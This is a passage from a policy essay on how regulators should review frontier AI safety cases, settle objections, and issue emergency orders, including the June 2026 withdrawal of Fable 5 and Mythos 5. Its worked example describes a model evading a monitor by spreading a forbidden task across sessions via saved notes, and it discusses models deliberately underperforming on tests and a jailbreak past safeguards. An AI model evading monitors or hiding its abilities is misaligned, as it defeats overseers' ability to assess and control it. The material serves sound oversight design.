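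Fees can also give companies influence over review deadlines. The FDA negotiates its fees and deadlines with the drug industry every five years, and the package for 2028 to 2032 took more than a year to agree, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). An agency whose income depends on the next agreement has a reason to keep the companies happy. Congress or Parliament could avoid this by setting AI fees in law and not linking them to how fast the regulator works. The proposed FDA package includes one idea worth copying, an independent study of why the agency misses and extends deadlines.

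The 2008 drug study argues, in a passage that Psychiatric Times quotes, that relying more on staffing than on stricter deadlines would make review just as efficient without the added safety risk. The queue model partly supports this, since a few extra reviewers shorten the wait far more than a deadline could. But a regulator with plenty of staff and no deadline might still take too long, so it probably needs both.

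### Provisional approval

If time runs out before a review is finished, the regulator could allow a limited release instead of choosing between full approval and refusal. Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible, and wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first. For example, a provisional approval could let 50 such organizations use a model for 60 days while reviewers settle the remaining objections.

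This would suit models that developers run on their own computers, but not models with published weights. A regulator also should not use it when it is unclear whether a model might escape its developer's control, because wider use could itself cause the harm.

Provisional approvals also tend to become permanent. Once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it hurts them, so officials will hesitate to do it. The approval should therefore lapse automatically on a fixed date unless the regulator accepts the full case. The developer would have a strong reason to answer objections quickly, and a regulator that kept missing its deadlines would have to explain to those customers why they were about to lose access.

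## How objections are recorded, answered and closed

Reviewers can waste much of their limited time on a vague objection. If they tell a developer only that its monitoring "seems weak", the two sides may argue for weeks, because nobody has said what would count as an answer.

### From first note to closure

Suppose a reviewer writes in the margin of a safety case, "Does the monitor still work if the model can save notes?" To turn this question into an objection, the reviewer should state which claim they dispute, why it might be false, and what evidence or change would resolve the objection. Specifying the evidence or change in advance prevents the developer from responding with a loosely related test and the reviewer from asking for more after the developer has provided it.

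The reviewer also has to grade the objection, and can do so by how much it would weaken the safety case if it were right. If the main claim would fail, the objection should block acceptance. If the main claim would survive with less support, the developer should still have to answer the objection, but perhaps after a limited release. The developer can correct mistakes in wording in the next revision.

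An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who challenges an agency position rates safety significance, urgency and complexity separately, each as high, medium or low (NRC, 2023). Separate ratings would help an AI regulator plan its work, because equally serious objections can take very different amounts of time to check. A report that engineers have switched off a monitor may take an hour, while a doubt about whether a model is hiding its abilities could take months.

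Both sides should agree on what an objection means before anyone starts answering it. At the NRC, the panel that examines a dissent writes a short summary of the issues and sends it to the employee who raised it for comment. If the employee doesn't reply within ten business days, the panel can go ahead. An AI developer might get two days to say whether it understands an objection, not whether it agrees.

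The developer then sends evidence, changes the system or narrows its claim, and the reviewer records the result:

- **Refuted.** The evidence shows that the objection was wrong.
- **Fixed.** The objection was right, the developer changed something, and a reviewer checked that the change worked.
- **Accepted as remaining risk.** The doubt is still there, but someone with the authority to accept it has done so and written down why.
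- **Open.** None of these things has happened yet.

Recording "refuted" and "fixed" separately is useful because a fix can be reversed. If the developer answered an objection by adding a filter, an engineer might remove the filter a year later to make the model faster. For each fixed objection, the record should therefore list what has to stay in place.

Objections can be closed with short documents. In *Technical Support*, a work order for a specialist contractor, the British nuclear regulator ONR asked for a short closure note on two regulatory issues and a technical opinion of under ten pages on each of four others.

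### Accepting a case with doubts left in it

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that under Assurance 2.0, the method DeepMind's outside reviewers used, a case can be complete with unresolved defeaters if someone accepts them. An unresolved defeater means the conclusion might be wrong, but the chance of that may be small, or the harm limited. A regulator that insisted on refuting every defeater would reject almost any case and punish developers for searching hard for defeaters.

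A developer must do more than mention a doubt, or "defeater", to accept it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends checking that someone has assessed the risk from each remaining defeater, communicated it and accepted it. DeepMind had not estimated this risk for the defeaters it listed. The paper also suggests that reviewers estimate the remaining risk before reading the developer's estimate, to avoid bias.

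Some doubts deserve more patience than others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes four kinds:

- **Deductiveness doubt:** the reasoning may not hold together.
- **Evidential doubt:** the evidence may be too weak or unreliable.
- **Interior doubt:** a step is logically valid but may be unsound in the setting where people will use the system.
- **Contextual doubt:** something outside the developer's control may change, such as the skill of attackers.

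Monitoring after release can help with contextual doubt, because the developer can watch for changes in context and respond. It is a poor reason to leave deductiveness doubt unresolved, since the developer can often fix bad reasoning before release with little effort.

Some authors measure confidence in a safety case by counting resolved defeaters, a method called Baconian probability. A case with 19 of its 20 defeaters resolved scores 19|20. The method doesn't specify how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. The unresolved defeater could be fatal to the case, and a developer could raise its score by listing easy defeaters and answering them. A regulator can use the count to track progress, but not to decide whether to accept a case.

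### One claim, two objections

Suppose a developer wants 50 engineers to use a new model and claims that the model cannot evade the company's monitoring software. It defines this as the monitor missing fewer than 1% of attempts. As evidence, it told the model to break a rule without the monitor noticing, and the monitor caught all 300 attempts. If the monitor really missed 1% of attempts, it would have a perfect record only about 5% of the time:

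0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The figures look good, but reviewers raise two objections.

| | Memory objection | Holding-back objection |
|---|---|---|
| Why the claim may be false | The tests left out the memory and tools that the engineers' version has | The model may have recognized the tests and failed on purpose |
| What would answer it | 300 attempts with memory and tools, and no misses | Proof that the model was trying its hardest |
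| Grade | Blocks acceptance | Blocks acceptance |
| Developer's response | A better monitor and a new test | Fewer permissions, human approval of code changes and a three-month limit |
| Final state | Fixed | Accepted as remaining risk, for these 50 engineers only |

The developer answers the memory objection by repeating the test with the missing features. This time the monitor misses nine attempts, because the model saved notes and spread the forbidden task over several sessions. The developer changes the monitor so that it compares sessions. The reviewers then write 300 new tasks, because a monitor adjusted to the old ones might do no better on others. The monitor catches every attempt in the new tasks, and the reviewers close the objection.

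A new test can't settle the holding-back objection. A model that could evade the monitor but hid this would produce about the same results as a model that couldn't, so another 3,000 attempts of the same kind would add almost nothing. DeepMind's reviewers raised the same objection to its tests. The developer could train a copy of the model to evade the monitor and see how good it gets. This would be useful evidence but not proof, because the copy might hold back during training too.

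The developer can still limit the damage if the objection is right. It removes the model's access to passwords, security code and its own weights, and has a person approve every change to shared code. The acceptance lapses after three months, or earlier if the model does something in real use that it failed to do in tests. It could be reasonable to let 50 engineers use the model on these terms. If the developer later wanted to give it to the whole company with full permissions, the same objection should block the plan, because a mistake would do far more damage.

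### What ONR and the FDA require of applicants

ONR and the FDA both separate small questions from objections that can stop an application.

| Step | What it means | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| ONR query | ONR needs clarification or more information, and may not have found anything wrong | Answer it |
| ONR observation | ONR has found a possible shortfall | Submit a resolution plan and do new work |
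| ONR issue | ONR has found a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance of the design | Submit a resolution plan and do new work, with acceptance at stake |
| FDA information request | Reviewers need more data or have found a flaw that is easy to correct | Send the data or correction, preferably before the review period ends |
| FDA complete response letter | The FDA will not approve the application in its present form | Fix every listed deficiency and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for the opportunity of a hearing |

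ONR can turn a query into an observation or an issue if the applicant doesn't answer it properly, or start with an observation or an issue if the problem is serious. The applicant explains in a resolution plan what work it will do, how long this will take and which documents it will update. It may later choose a different solution, which is sensible because ONR cares about the result. The design assessment is voluntary, so ignoring an observation breaks no law, but ONR could refuse to accept the design.

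ONR's *Selected Spent Fuel Interim Storage Technology ALARP Demonstration* (2020) is an observation about how the HPR1000 reactor would store used fuel. ONR sent it on September 23 and asked for an acknowledgement by October 14 and an agreed resolution plan by October 30. The form also names an earlier related observation and the six other technical specialties involved. An AI regulator could copy this form but would need shorter deadlines, since taking 37 days to agree on a plan would use up much of a 90-day review.

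The applicant and ONR also agree on a cut-off date for answers. If concerns remain at the end, ONR can give an interim acceptance and publish those concerns, which it calls "GDA issues", with the plans for resolving them. This is fairly safe for a reactor because accepting a design doesn't let anyone build it. Accepting an AI safety case would usually put the model into use, so an interim acceptance would need tight limits on who could use it.

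ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* describes plans to replace the current guidance by spring 2027 and complete design assessments within two years. The names of the steps may change, though ONR intends to keep its safety standards.

Under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, FDA reviewers should promptly tell a company about flaws it can easily correct. They ordinarily hold major scientific issues for the complete response letter, because managers as well as reviewers need to consider the whole application. The letter lists all the specific deficiencies the agency has found and, when possible, recommends how to fix them. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn after giving the company 30 days to object.

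The FDA used to send either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter, until the rule *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (Federal Register, 2008) replaced both with the complete response letter. A single kind of letter is simpler, but readers can no longer tell from its name how close the drug is to approval. An AI regulator could avoid this by grading each objection in its letter.

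ONR's approach seems better for frontier AI, because a developer that learns of a serious flaw in week two has time to fix it. The FDA's complete list also helps, because the company knows everything it has to fix. A regulator could combine the two by sending objections as reviewers find them, then issuing a full list about halfway through the review. After that, reviewers would add an objection only if new evidence had appeared or the flaw could cause severe harm.

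### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some objections stay open because the two sides disagree about a fact, such as whether the monitor was on during a test or whether the tested model was the one the developer plans to release. A reviewer with access to logs and digital fingerprints can usually settle such questions.

Disagreements about method are harder to settle. The DeepMind reviewers mainly disputed what the company's tests measured, not the scores. More scores wouldn't resolve that, but checking the tests themselves might. For example, the developer could train a model to be good at evading monitors and see whether the company's test detects the ability. If it doesn't, another model's low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

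Other disagreements are about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose both sides agree that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster this year. The developer thinks the model's medical benefits justify the risk, and the reviewer doesn't. More testing could change the estimate, but it can't determine how much risk the public should bear.

Many objections combine questions of fact, method and acceptable risk. In the holding-back example, the question of fact is whether the model deliberately failed, the question of method is whether any test could reveal this, and the question of acceptable risk is how much doubt to tolerate. Reviewers can separate these by asking whether the two sides would still disagree if they had every log and test result they wanted. If so, the reviewers should stop requesting tests and send the question to the adjudicator. They should also keep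 complaints about procedure, such as late replies, out of the list of objections; the FDA has an ombudsman for such complaints.

### Dissent inside the review body

Reviewers may also disagree. If the regulator tells the adjudicator only what the majority thinks, a correct objection may never reach anyone outside the team.

The NRC has two formal procedures for employees' objections. The non-concurrence process lets them object to a draft before the agency settles its position, and the differing professional opinion process lets them challenge a position after the agency has adopted it. In the second process, a panel, normally of three people, examines each challenge. The dissenter may supply a list of candidates, from which one member is chosen. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel may not consider the dissenter's motives or qualifications.

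The panel's report is not binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and has a reason to defend the document. Employees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to its commissioners. Contractors can use the process but cannot appeal, which would be a serious gap for an AI regulator that relied on outside specialists.

The NRC prohibits reprisals against dissenters. When it revised its process for handling dissent in 2023, it took account of a 2018 study of reprisals and fear of speaking up. Former commissioners, managers and staff discussed how to improve the process at a workshop in June 2025, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

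Delay would be the main problem with using the NRC's process for AI. The agency aims to decide a differing opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, or about ten months in total. By then a developer might have released two more models. The NRC also has a faster option, in which a program manager spends up to ten business days trying to get the dissenter and the decision-maker to agree.

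An AI regulator should put most of its effort into handling dissent before the decision, particularly when a developer wants to publish a model's weights and nobody could reverse a mistake. A dissenting reviewer could explain the objection in one page, and a colleague who had not worked on the case could spend two or three days checking it. The objection and the colleague's written findings would go to the adjudicator with the majority's recommendation. Similarly, papers that go to the NRC's commissioners should include any significant differing opinions.

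### What to publish

At the NRC, a dissenter can ask the agency to consider releasing the case file, but the manager who decided the dispute also has the final say on what the public sees. An AI regulator should give that choice to someone else, because a manager who rejected a warning may not want outsiders to read it.

Like ONR, an AI regulator could publish its objections and the plans for resolving them, after removing commercial and security details. It could add the grade and final state of each objection. Entries for accepted risks need the most detail, because the public bears those risks. They should include who accepted the risk, the reasons, any dissent, and what would make the regulator reconsider.

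Some details of an objection should stay secret, at least for a while. If a reviewer finds a way around a monitor, publishing the method before the developer fixes the problem would help attackers. DeepMind's reviewers suggest that developers with restricted evidence at least state that it exists and explain its role in the argument. A regulator could treat a sensitive objection the same way, publishing the objection's grade and the claim it challenges but withholding the method.

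## Who decides when reviewer and developer still disagree

If a review ends with an objection still open, an adjudicator has to decide whether the developer can go ahead. The law also has to specify who must prove what and whether people can use the model during the dispute. These rules can matter more than who the adjudicator is.

### Six possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Knowledge | Speed | Independence | Appeal |
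|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | Knows the case best | Days | Low, because it judges its own objection | To a senior official |
| A senior official who did not do the review | Good, with staff to question | About a month | Moderate | To higher officials, then a court |
| An expert panel | Strong on methods, weaker on the company's systems | Days or weeks for a narrow question | High if members have no stake | To a court, if the panel's decision is binding |
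| A minister | Depends on advisers | Hours if necessary | Free of the reviewer, but not of politics | To a court |
| A tribunal | Good if some members are technical | Months or years | High | To the agency's heads or a court |
| A court | Little technical knowledge | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Highest | To a higher court |

A reviewer can settle small objections, such as whether a corrected test report is complete. But the reviewer shouldn't make the final decision on an objection that blocks a release, because someone who has defended an objection for weeks will find it hard to drop.

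At the FDA, senior officials decide such disputes. A drug company that disagrees with the division reviewing its drug can appeal to the next manager up, and then to the one above that. The agency aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. The manager considers only the evidence the division had, so a company can't use an appeal to get new data past the reviewers. These decisions are quick and well informed, but the manager works with the reviewers every day and may not want to embarrass them.

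US nuclear regulation settles disagreements more independently but more slowly. The NRC sends contested licensing questions to a board that normally has one lawyer and two technical experts. In 1997 a group of utilities applied to store used reactor fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, where Air Force F-16s regularly flew overhead. In 2003 the board found that the chance of a jet hitting the site was more than four in a million per year, above the limit of one in a million. The utilities then argued that most crashes would not break open a storage cask, and in 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one. They got their license in 2006, nearly nine years after applying.

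The board in Utah applied a numerical safety limit to disputed evidence, which many judges would struggle to do. It also heard objections from the state of Utah, whereas only the company can appeal an FDA decision. But the case took nine years, longer than any AI developer could wait. An AI tribunal would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days and would have to hear one or two narrow questions rather than the whole safety case.

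### Burdens and standards of proof

Suppose an objection leaves a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. The adjudicator must block the system if the developer has to show with 99% confidence that it is safe, but must let it through if the government has to show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous.

Replacing the adjudicator can change the decision only when adjudicators' estimates fall on both sides of the rule's threshold. If six adjudicators looked at the same evidence and estimated the chance of danger at anywhere from 4% to 30%, all six would block the system under the first rule and allow it under the second.

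A simple calculation helps show where the line should be. Let *p* be the chance that the system is unsafe, *H* the harm from releasing an unsafe system, and *D* the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking is better on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H)

If approving an unsafe system would be 99 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the adjudicator should block any system with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. "More likely than not" is the right standard only if the two mistakes are equally bad, which is implausible when the harm would be catastrophic.

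The same formula justifies shorter restrictions on weaker evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm within days unless someone stopped it, and each day of delay costs $10 million. A three-day halt would be worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded about 3%, but a 90-day halt would require a chance above about 47%. A law could therefore let officials stop a model briefly on reasonable suspicion, but require much stronger evidence to keep it offline.

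Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and statutes use words such as "substantial evidence" instead of percentages. The burden of proof still has a large effect when evidence is missing. For example, no test can settle the objection that a model may be deliberately underperforming, so the side with the burden usually loses that dispute.

Whether the model stays on hold during the dispute also affects how both sides behave. A developer wants a quick decision if its model is on hold, but has a strong incentive to ask for another hearing if the model is already earning money.

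### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government, without using any set review process, made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on June 9. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

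The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world "until further notice" (NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.

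The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But NewsTimes reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

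David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, has given part of its side of the story. According to the Miami Herald (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and acted "reluctantly" when it refused. If so, the company had some warning, but it still had no published standard to meet and no hearing.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

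The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick decided the safeguards were sufficient for listed organizations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

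Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

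It is hard to judge whether the order was justified, because the government never published its evidence and the most detailed account comes from the company it restricted. Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. If that is right, the report was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5. Officials may have had classified information, or worried that one bypass meant there were worse ones. But a filter against one technique would not address a worry about others, so it's unclear what changed their minds.

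The way the government made the decision is easier to criticize. A proper objection would have identified the disputed claim and the evidence that would settle it, and Anthropic could have answered before or soon after losing access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the secrecy led some people to suspect the government of singling out the company. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) also raised concerns about process and transparency, but insisted that the government could not be passive about such models.

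### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would create a formal process for stopping a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A referral from a private assessor could prompt such an order, but the Secretary would not need one. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out these steps:

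- **Day 0.** The Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- **By day 10.** The developer can ask for a hearing and see all the information behind the order.
- **Within 30 days of that request.** The Secretary decides the challenge and has the burden of showing "adequate evidence" for the order.
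- **By day 45.** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- **For 90 days after a final order.** The restriction stays in force, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. The developer could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn an order that was arbitrary or unlawful. Filing the case would not suspend the order. A developer that violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

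The trigger is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A 10% chance of mass deaths could qualify, so the Secretary would not have to show that disaster was more likely than not. The bill is less clear on whether a model poses a "present" risk if the harm is still a year away. Congress should settle this, especially for models with published weights, because thousands of people may have copies by the time an attack is close.

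Under these orders, the government would still ordinarily bear the burden. A developer could release a model with a poor safety case unless the Secretary found an imminent danger. The MONITOR Act would instead require the developer to wait for approval.

The Secretary rules on a challenge to the Secretary's own order, which is an obvious weakness of the hearing. The Secretary can appoint a hearing officer, but the bill doesn't require the officer to be independent. Congress could assign the hearing to a judge or a three-member technical tribunal and keep the 30-day deadline.

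The bill might not have prevented the June order either. It would ban other federal restrictions on a model only if the government's reason was an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was that foreign military intelligence might get access to the model, so a future Secretary could try to use export law in the same way.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the ARI blueprint

Anthropic's draft bill would involve a court much earlier. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main provisions. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon,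 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

The draft's thresholds for harm are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. The larger difference is that the government would have to convince a judge before it could block anything. In the meantime, people could presumably keep using the model unless the judge granted a temporary order.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a compromise in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A senior official could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

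| | Who decides first | When a court gets involved | Status of the model during the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Commerce Secretary | Only if someone sues | Offline indefinitely |
| July FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | After a final order, except for constitutional claims | Restricted for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Before any restriction | Presumably available until the judge acts |
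| ARI blueprint | A named senior official | Within 72 hours, or the order lapses | Halted until the court rules or time runs out |

These differences would have mattered in the June case, when the models were offline for 18 days. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have kept them offline that long without any ordinary court review. Under ARI's rules, the government would have had to go to court by Monday evening. Under Anthropic's draft, it would have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage before restricting the models, and a few software flaws would probably not have been enough.

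ARI's version looks best for emergencies. It lets the government act within hours but soon requires it to explain its decision to someone outside the administration. Seventy-two hours is very little time to prepare a technical case, so a week might work better. The fixed limit also needs care, because a dangerous model could go back into use if the court doesn't rule in time.

ARI wants a different rule for ordinary disputes. Each developer would have to state in its safety framework when it would stop development or deployment. If the developer and government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until they resolved the dispute.

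ARI illustrates this with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Government testers find that its new model is better at hacking than the company thought. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond. It agrees to rerun its tests and add safeguards, and keeps the model out of internal use while it does so. The exchange takes a few weeks.

This is a sensible procedure, but Unicorn gives in, so the story doesn't cover the hardest case, in which a developer is sure its safeguards are good enough and refuses. Someone other than the examiner who wrote the letter would then have to decide. A senior official could do this within two weeks, with advice from a few panel members if the dispute was about test methods.

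The Commons business committee proposed a British regulator that could pause or prohibit a deployment. A pause would suit a dispute that more evidence could settle, while a prohibition should require a stronger case and a full right of appeal. Parliament would have to decide whether the staff who raised the objection could order either one. British courts normally review only whether an official decision was lawful, so Parliament would also have to decide whether the developer could appeal on the facts as well as the law.

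### How far courts should defer

Judges usually know much less about AI than the officials whose decisions they review. In 1983 the US Supreme Court said courts should defer especially when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean, but left most of their deference on technical facts in place. A court reviewing a FRONTIER Act order would therefore decide for itself what "imminent" means, but would probably accept a reasoned estimate of how well a model can hack.

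That division of work is reasonable, because a judge can't rerun a sabotage test but can check whether officials considered the developer's answer and whether their reasons match their evidence. A judge's review would have been useful in June, when one of the main questions was whether remote access counts as an export, which a judge can answer without understanding jailbreaks.

A court conducting such a review might approve a bad decision that is well explained. The remedy is to get better technical judgment before the dispute reaches court, for instance by requiring an independent expert's report. Courts can also appoint their own technical advisers.

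Deference would help much less under Anthropic's draft, because the judge would make the first decision instead of reviewing someone else's. If two respected experts disagreed about whether a model could escape its developer's control, the judge would have to choose between them. The government would bear the burden of proof, so any remaining uncertainty would favor releasing the model.

Courts can also issue conflicting rulings. Anthropic sued after the Pentagon labeled it a national security risk earlier in 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action, but an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk (2026). The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by sending all challenges to one district court.

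### Political misuse

The government and Anthropic were in conflict before the June order. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, since Sacks's account and the Amazon report offer another explanation, but outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without published reasons.

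An order that lasts only a short time can do a developer a lot of damage. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public shortly before the government took its best models offline. The threat of an order may be enough to make a developer accept informal demands that never reach a court. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the supposedly voluntary review of new models as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

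The FRONTIER Act would usefully require the Secretary to send every order to congressional committees within three days, publish final orders and say what would get them lifted. Yet the Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary for AI Security, who is supposed to have the technical expertise. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published relevant methods, so a Secretary who never published any could skip it. Congress should require an assessment before every final order, signed by the staff who wrote it.

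The Secretary could also misuse the power by ignoring an assessor's warning about a friendly company. The assessor could not appeal under the bill, because there would be no order to challenge. The Secretary should have to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress. A tribunal could then hear the assessor's appeal, much as the nuclear board heard Utah's objections.

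Letting a minister stop a model briefly, and having a more independent body decide on anything longer, seems better than relying on either alone. A judge or tribunal may be too slow when a model is already attacking other companies' systems, and someone has to answer to the public for stopping a product that millions of people use.

### Developers drafting the test they will face

Anthropic's draft also shows the risk of letting developers write their own rules. Neely (2026) argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that regulated companies tend to set requirements they can meet. The most important details are often dull, such as who has the burden of proof and what "imminent" means. Four months earlier, Anthropic had lost two models to the kind of order that its draft would make much harder to issue.

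Safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer criticized it for making models harder to block and for setting no standards or licensing requirements for outside evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Anthropic replied that the draft represents proposals it published in June. A spokesperson called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company also promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, saying its wording was not precise enough. In the draft's favor, it would give the government an explicit power to go to court, which the government currently lacks. The draft's thresholds also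 resemble those in California's laws, so Anthropic did not just invent an easy test.

Developers know things that legislators need to know, such as how long it takes to withdraw a model safely or which test results are too noisy to rely on. ARI would let them contribute to standards but not write them. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to the law itself. They could take technical advice from developers in public, then have people with no stake in the companies draft the burden of proof, the trigger for an order and the rules on appeal. They could also test each draft against the June case and a few invented ones, including one in which the government is right about the danger but can't yet prove it.
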